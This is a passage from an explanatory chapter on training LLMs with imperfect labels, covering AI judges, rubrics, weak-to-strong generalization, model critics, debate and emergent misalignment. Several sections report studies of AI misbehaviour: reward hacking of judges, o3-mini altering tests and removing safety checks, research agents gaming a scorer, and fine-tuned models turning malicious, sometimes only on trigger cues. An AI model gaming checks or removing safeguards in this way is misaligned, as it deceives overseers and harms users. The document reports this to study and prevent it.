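Developers can also train a model on the text of the rules. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model is given the relevant part of a written specification and reasons about how it applies before answering a prompt. A second model, which can also read the specification, scores the results. Developers then fine-tune the model on the high-scoring results with the specification removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall the rules. Labellers don't write demonstrations or compare answers, but people still write the specification, decide which rule takes priority when two conflict,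 and label borderline cases to test whether the model interprets the specification as they intended.

These methods can hide ambiguity. Suppose the rule for the tenants' assistant is to recommend a lawyer "when the case is serious". Ten labellers would disagree about what counts as serious, which would show the developer that the rule is unclear. A single AI judge may apply one reading to every letter, so the developer would see no disagreement and could miss the problem.

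### Rubrics that a model applies

An expert writes a rubric's requirements once for each prompt, and an AI judge then decides whether each new answer meets them. If requirement $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the verdict $c_k$ is 1 or 0, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a lawyer assigns 5 points for the correct deadline, 3 for stating the sum in dispute and 2 for a polite tone. A letter whose only fault is a wrong deadline gets 5 points out of 10, a score of 0.5. If the AI judge misses the error, the letter scores 1.

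With a rubric, the expert no longer has to read thousands of answers, but the rubric can be wrong, and so can the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of training on medical rubrics in which a weak judge gave answers credit for new requirements. At first 39% of those new credits were wrong, and later in training 65% were. The error rate did not rise in this way with a stronger judge. Yet when other AI judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those from before the training on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out what makes an answer good, so an expert should regularly read some high-scoring answers without looking at the rubric.

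Giving the rubric's writer a good answer to work from also helps. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, while one trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0.

### Biases of AI judges

AI judges accept wrong answers more often than rules do. On 500 mathematics problems, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. $J$ was therefore about 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the rule.

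*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases of AI judges, which tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models similar to themselves. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the preference for the first answer but does not correct the other two biases.

Some AI judges accept answers with no content. In one study, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols such as a colon, or stock openings such as "Thought Process:", 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Adding more AI judges helps less than adding people who err independently, because the AI judges share many errors. Nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two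 independent votes.

How well AI judges agree with people depends on the task. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. AI judges do worse elsewhere. In a test on general questions, where people had labelled the answers right or wrong, an AI verifier ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier. Scoring answers by the probability a model gave to the reference answer ranked them correctly about 90% of the time.

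In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers and the AI agents identified overlapping problems in 74% of cases. But the engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. An AI review may therefore miss many tests that would reward incomplete work.

### Human labels in current recipes

Openly published training recipes show that developers can build a capable assistant without asking people to compare two answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the preference data for the open Olmo 3 models.

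| Preference data | Pairs | Who or what decided the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, delta learning | 125,000 | Nobody: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion one the rejected answer |
| Olmo 3, judged pairs | 125,000 | GPT-4.1, choosing among answers from 23 open models |
| Olmo 3, longer conversations | 10,000 | Synthetic data, no human comparison |
| Tülu 3 | Not counted here | A GPT model |
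| Claude 4 | Not disclosed | People for some pairs, share not disclosed |
| GPT-4 and later | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Delta learning assumes that the larger model's answer is better and that the student can learn from the difference, even if neither answer is excellent. It costs almost nothing because nobody reads the answers, but it does not always work. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs generated with two smaller Qwen3 models underperformed when used to train a 1-billion-parameter student.

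The label in delta learning records which model wrote the answer, so training can reward anything the larger model does more often. Blank and colleagues asked models factual questions that they answered correctly, then had the user insist that the answer was wrong. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards, although the data contained no examples of a model giving in this way. Training on the delta pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the increase from the full dataset.

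Human labels still influence Olmo 3 indirectly. GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 models were themselves post-trained, and OpenAI and Alibaba do not disclose how many human labels they used. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports using part of the labelled FLAN collection late in pretraining. A figure of zero human comparisons therefore covers only one stage of the model's training.

Nobody outside the company can calculate the share for a closed model. Developers pay labelling brokers large sums, which shows that people still do much of the work, though some of that money buys rubrics and test questions rather than comparisons.

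### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A developer doesn't have to choose between a few expensive labels and many biased ones. Suppose an AI judge has scored $N$ letters, and both the judge and a lawyer have scored $n$ others. If $f(x)$ is the judge's score for letter $x$ and $y$ is the lawyer's, the estimate of the lawyers' average score is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

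The first term is the average AI score, and the second is the average gap between human and AI scores on the letters that have both. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

Say the judge approves 82% of 10,000 letters. Lawyers and the judge both mark another 200, drawn at random from the same source:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer approves | 140 | 6 |
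| Lawyer rejects | 26 | 28 |

The lawyers approve 146 of the 200 letters and the judge approves 166, so the average gap is $-20/200$, or −10 points. The corrected estimate is 72%. Pooling all 10,200 labels would have given 81.8%, because the human labels make up only 2% of the total.

The correction also makes the estimate slightly more precise, with a margin of error of 5.4 points, compared with 6.2 points for the 200 human labels alone. If the judge had disagreed with the lawyers on 8% of the letters instead of 16%, the margin would have been about 3.9 points, the same as 500 human labels would give.

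The same idea works in training. The developer computes the usual loss on the AI-labelled pairs, then adds the human-label loss minus the AI-label loss on the pairs that have both. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, study a version that multiplies the AI contribution by an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{human}}^{n} + \lambda\big(L_{\text{AI}}^{N} - L_{\text{AI}}^{n}\big)$$

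The superscripts show which set of pairs each loss covers. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the AI labels. For the letters, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.65, which lowers the margin to 5.1 points. Millions more AI labels would hardly reduce it further, because having only 200 human labels limits how small it can get.

Frankel and colleagues get below that floor by accepting some bias. Their method gives the human correction less than full weight when the AI labels seem nearly unbiased. In the example, their formula would keep 94% of the correction if the true gap were 10 points, but only 13% if it were 1 point. But with 200 letters, the developer can measure the gap only with a standard error of 2.7 points, and so cannot tell a 1-point gap from none.

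### When the correction fails

The method assumes that the letters with both labels come from the same source as the rest. If lawyers check only disputes about deposits, the measured gap may not apply to letters about repairs. Xia and colleagues give more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones, but this cannot help if the human-labelled set contains no letters about repairs.

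A gap can also go out of date as the model changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that an AI verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A correction based on the old answers would have missed most of that decline. The developer should collect new human labels whenever training noticeably changes the outputs.

The human labels have to be right, too. If rushed lawyers overlook false deadlines, the method will reproduce their average, including those mistakes. It also corrects only the average, and a random sample of 200 will contain too few rare cases, such as evictions, to show whether the judge is dangerously lenient on them.

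In training, the correction can also reward memorising, as rDPO can. When the person and the judge disagree on a pair, the human loss minus the AI loss equals $-s$, where $s$ is the score gap in favour of the person's choice. A model that memorises the pair can therefore lower the loss without limit by increasing $s$. A developer with only a few hundred human labels should track the loss on separate human-labelled pairs and stop training when it starts to rise.

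### Choosing a substitute for each task

Before relying on any substitute for labellers, a developer should have people label about 200 random outputs, run the substitute on the same outputs, and compare how many it wrongly accepts with how many it wrongly rejects. Wrong acceptances deserve more attention because training may teach the model to produce bad outputs that the substitute accepts.

| Task | Signal to try first | What people still do |
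|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, such as the interest owed on a deposit | A program that compares answers, with a second look at rejected ones | Check the reference answers and read a sample of rejections |
| Code | Tests that the model cannot see or edit | Try the tests on several different correct solutions and on some incomplete ones |
| Long expert work, such as a letter that cites the law | A rubric applied by an AI judge | Write the rubric from a good example and re-mark random answers as training proceeds |
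| A clear policy, such as when to refuse | A written specification with AI feedback | Settle conflicts between rules and label borderline cases |
| Tone and style | AI comparisons, corrected with human ones | Compare a random sample, drawn from the users the product serves |
| Matters on which users want different things | Human labels, kept separate by group | Choose the rule and hear from those who lose by it |
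| Rare cases with serious harm, such as evictions | Expert labels on cases the developer has searched out | Judge each case, with enough time and the relevant law |

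## Checking what a model learns beyond its labels

Lawyers can decide the right answers in cases where someone could lose their home, but most of the labels used to train the tenants' assistant will come from people or AI judges who are sometimes wrong. The trained model can be better than those labels if it learned the right answers in pretraining and the labels only train it to give them. But training on bad answers in one subject can also change how a model behaves in others, so it can be worse than the labels suggest.

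### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when people have to label the work of models that know more than they do. No such models existed to test, so the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, put a small model in the labeller's place. The weak model learns a task from correct labels and then labels a fresh set of items, with some mistakes. A strong model trains on those labels, and a second copy of it trains on correct labels to show the ceiling. The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), here in the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025):

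$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that named 56.6% of pictures correctly. A newer vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was $7.6/18.3$, or about 0.42. A model with a higher PGR can still be less accurate. A smaller student had a PGR of 0.58, but it reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones.

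The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied its labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40%, depending on how much weaker the supervisor was. When predicting the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest of the three to ordinary RLHF, and the researchers concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to models that surpass people.

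Some changes to training improved the results. One adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they differ from the label. On the language tasks with the widest gap, this raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward models, first training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. No method worked in every setting.

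### Which mistakes the student copies

With enough data, a student averages out its supervisor's random errors, as a reward model does with labellers' slips, but it copies mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern. Pretraining gives the student a chance to avoid copying them when data is limited. Suppose a model learns from a trainee lawyer who labels 80% of letters correctly but gets every letter about lodgers wrong. The rule "approve letters that are legally sound" matches 80% of the labels, while "approve what the trainee approves" matches all of them. If the model already represents legal soundness, it may learn the first rule from a few examples and pick up the trainee's errors about lodgers only with further training. Burns and colleagues saw this pattern in their reward models. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first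 pass through the data.

For tasks with two possible answers, the student's accuracy depends on how many mistakes it copies:

$$\text{student accuracy} = w\,a + (1-w)(1-b)$$

Here $w$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $a$ is the share of its correct labels that the student reproduces, and $b$ is the share of its wrong labels that the student reproduces. With $w = 0.8$ and $a = 0.95$, the student is right 92% of the time if it copies a fifth of the supervisor's mistakes ($b = 0.2$), and 80% of the time if it copies four fifths ($b = 0.8$).

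Burns and colleagues tested this by giving students labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, the student could easily predict its labels and hardly improved on them. When the same number of errors were random, the student did much better than its labels. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

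In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Models may copy more of the mistakes that human labellers make, because web text contains a huge number of human mistakes and a language model pretrained on it can probably predict them well. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their results may be too optimistic. The pretraining text may also have covered many of their test tasks, which would make the right answers easier to elicit.

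### What later work has added

*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that, on the image task with AlexNet as supervisor, the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor dropped further below the student's ceiling. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. It advises against training for too long on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and those trained on correct ones. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can make a student fail entirely when the test items differ from the training items.

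Automated research has produced a much larger gain. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The student had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

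One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, shows how a student can reach a different answer from its supervisor. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of item and combines this with the strong base model's prediction. Suppose the supervisor picks answer A and is right on 80% of such items, which favours A by 4 to 1. If the base model gives answer B a probability of 90%, which favours B by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 4 for B, or 69%. If the base model gives B only 55%, the combined probability of B is 23%, so the supervisor's label stands.

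Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute the small gain to the base model's tendencies being too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those tendencies would help.

The 0.97 should also be read with caution. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and every score contained information about those labels. Some agents changed one uncertain prediction at a time and kept whichever version scored higher. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest by chance. The researchers therefore tested two of the methods on new tasks, in mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both, and the other failed on programming. A developer with only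 weak labels could not have run the search, because scoring the predictions required correct labels.

### Critiques written by a model

A developer can help people to label better instead of hoping that the student model will become more accurate than its labels. In an early attempt, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and an answer containing code, quote suspicious passages and explain what was wrong with them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

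To get training data with known faults, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train their critic with RLHF. Contractors working alone reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

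Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They often deleted comments they disagreed with, so their reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's own, though still more than those of contractors working alone. A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also reports more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training labels.

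A critic can help a labeller find more faults while making the labels less accurate overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 letters contain a serious fault. Alone, a labeller finds 50 of the faults and wrongly marks down 18 sound letters, so 93% of the labels are right. With a critic, the labeller finds 80 faults but wrongly marks down 90 sound letters, so only 89% of the labels are right. The critic may still be worth using if a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm. However, if all the labellers use the same critic, its false alarms lead them to make the same mistakes.

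McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second contractors who saw no critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. The reviewers may also have accepted some false complaints. The experiment still shows that one person's "flawless" rating is weak evidence that an answer has no flaws.

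The researchers did not train a model on labels made with the critic's help, so they could not say whether finding the extra bugs would lead to better answers. Their critic also learned from people's ratings, which the experiments with misled evaluators suggest is a risk. A critic rewarded for convincing people might learn to make false complaints more convincing.

### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it once the other model points it out. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

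In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with different prior beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After a debate, people were right only 70.1% of the time, while language models that imitated judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also records what each judge believed before the debate, so judges who already knew the answer do not count as successes for debate. The p-value in the last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect.

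| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, in one setting | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in the same setting | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

People improved on the questions they had heard debated, but more than two in five of their final judgements were still wrong. A p-value of 1.0 provides no evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit carried over to related subtopics. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more often right, so a developer could accept their verdicts and send the others to an expert.

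*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests when debate works on programming and logic problems whose answers a program can check. All the judges were language models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and debate had no effect.

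Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit. The developer of the tenants' assistant could therefore show labellers a letter with one critique, and test beforehand whether they look up the statutes it mentions.

### When narrow bad answers spread

When labellers miss a fault, the model may learn bad behaviour that goes beyond the fault itself. In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. On questions unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, and did not appear in models trained on secure code.

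Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with wrong advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on this data, asked them 44 unrelated questions, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which a labeller is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

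A model can also become misaligned without being given wrong answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned.

The researchers kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong answers to find how many it takes to misalign a model. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and at 75% for code, where it was mild. They warn that these are not safe limits, because earlier work on deliberately poisoned data changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. Signs of the change also appeared inside the model at 5% wrong answers, when its answers to the 44 questions still looked normal.

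### A character learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues found those signs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into millions of features. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then turned each one up or down to see how the model's behaviour changed. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several other important features were related to sarcasm.

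Their explanation resembles the persona hypothesis of Minder and colleagues, in which some of the characters that a model learns in pretraining are malicious. Strengthening such a character lowers the loss because it makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable, but the model also takes on the character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

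This explanation fits the existence of a threshold. Suppose, as a simplification, that training weighs a malicious writer against a well-meaning one. If a bad answer is $k$ times as likely to come from the malicious writer, and a good answer is $g$ times as likely to come from the well-meaning one, the malicious writer gains ground when the share of bad answers exceeds

$$f = \frac{\log g}{\log k + \log g}$$

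With $k = 10$ and $g = 2$, the threshold is 23%. If bad answers are only 1.3 times as likely to come from the malicious writer, because careless people often write them too, the threshold rises to 73%. These numbers are invented, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between health advice and code to how they generated the data. But the formula suggests that both the number of wrong answers and what they imply about their writer matter.

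### What clean data repairs and what it hides

Further training on good answers seemed to reverse the damage quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. With the same amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% did. The steps add up to 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.

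Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such a repair can be incomplete. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations also gave misaligned answers when prompts contained such cues.

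The cue can also be an everyday topic. Another experiment trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In terms of the mixture of writers, the model has learned to give the malicious writer more weight only after certain prompts, and good answers to other prompts don't change that.

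### How close this comes to ordinary mistakes

Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers written by a language model. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on natural human errors, including poor solutions to math problems and vulnerable functions from public software. After they excluded versions of GPT-4o that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Good human data produced nearly as much misalignment as bad human data, and neither strongly activated the feature for the malicious character. The researchers do not rule out a real effect from human data, especially if it is more clearly malicious.

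Occasional wrong clicks in a comparison dataset resemble these experiments even less, because better answers still get higher rewards. Errors that labellers share are more similar. For example, if labellers consistently approve confident but false legal advice, wrong answers get higher rewards throughout that subject.

Flawed automatic tests can have a related effect. Wang and colleagues examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming problems about 80% of the time, because its grader did not detect when it altered the tests. The model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. But it more often confidently answered questions that required tools it could not access, and it more often removed safety checks that slowed down its task.

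### Checks to run after training

A developer can use expert labels kept out of training to check whether a model has become more accurate than its labellers or has learned their mistakes. Lawyers label a random set of letters that ordinary labellers have also labelled, but they don't see those labels or any critique. The developer then calculates $b$, the share of the labellers' mistakes that the model repeats. If labellers are wrong on 16% of letters, a set of 500 contains about 80 mistakes, enough to estimate $b$ to within 11 percentage points.

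A model's rate of agreement with its labellers can also show whether it has learned their mistakes. A model that was always right would agree with them as often as they are right. If labellers are right 84% of the time and the model agrees with them 92% of the time, it disagrees with them on only 8% of items while they are wrong on 16%, so it must be repeating at least half of their mistakes. More labels from the same people will probably make it repeat more.

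Before and after training, the developer should also test the model on subjects that nobody labelled. For the tenants' assistant, these could include health, money and what it would do with power. The developer should ask each question once plainly and once with cues from the training data, such as a request to answer in a letter to a landlord. If a cue triggers bad behaviour 1% of the time, 300 answers to questions with that cue have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. When a fault appears, the developer should find and correct the training answers that resemble the cue, because adding good answers on other subjects may only hide the fault.

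The developer should measure accuracy at each level of difficulty, since labels are usually most reliable on easy items. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles too, but on the hardest they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. If 90% of the test letters are routine and the model gets 94% of those right, it can score 90% overall while getting only 54% of the difficult ones right. The developer should have lawyers sort the test letters by difficulty, then compare the model with its untrained version at each level. Letters harder than any level at which the model has proved reliable should go to a lawyer.
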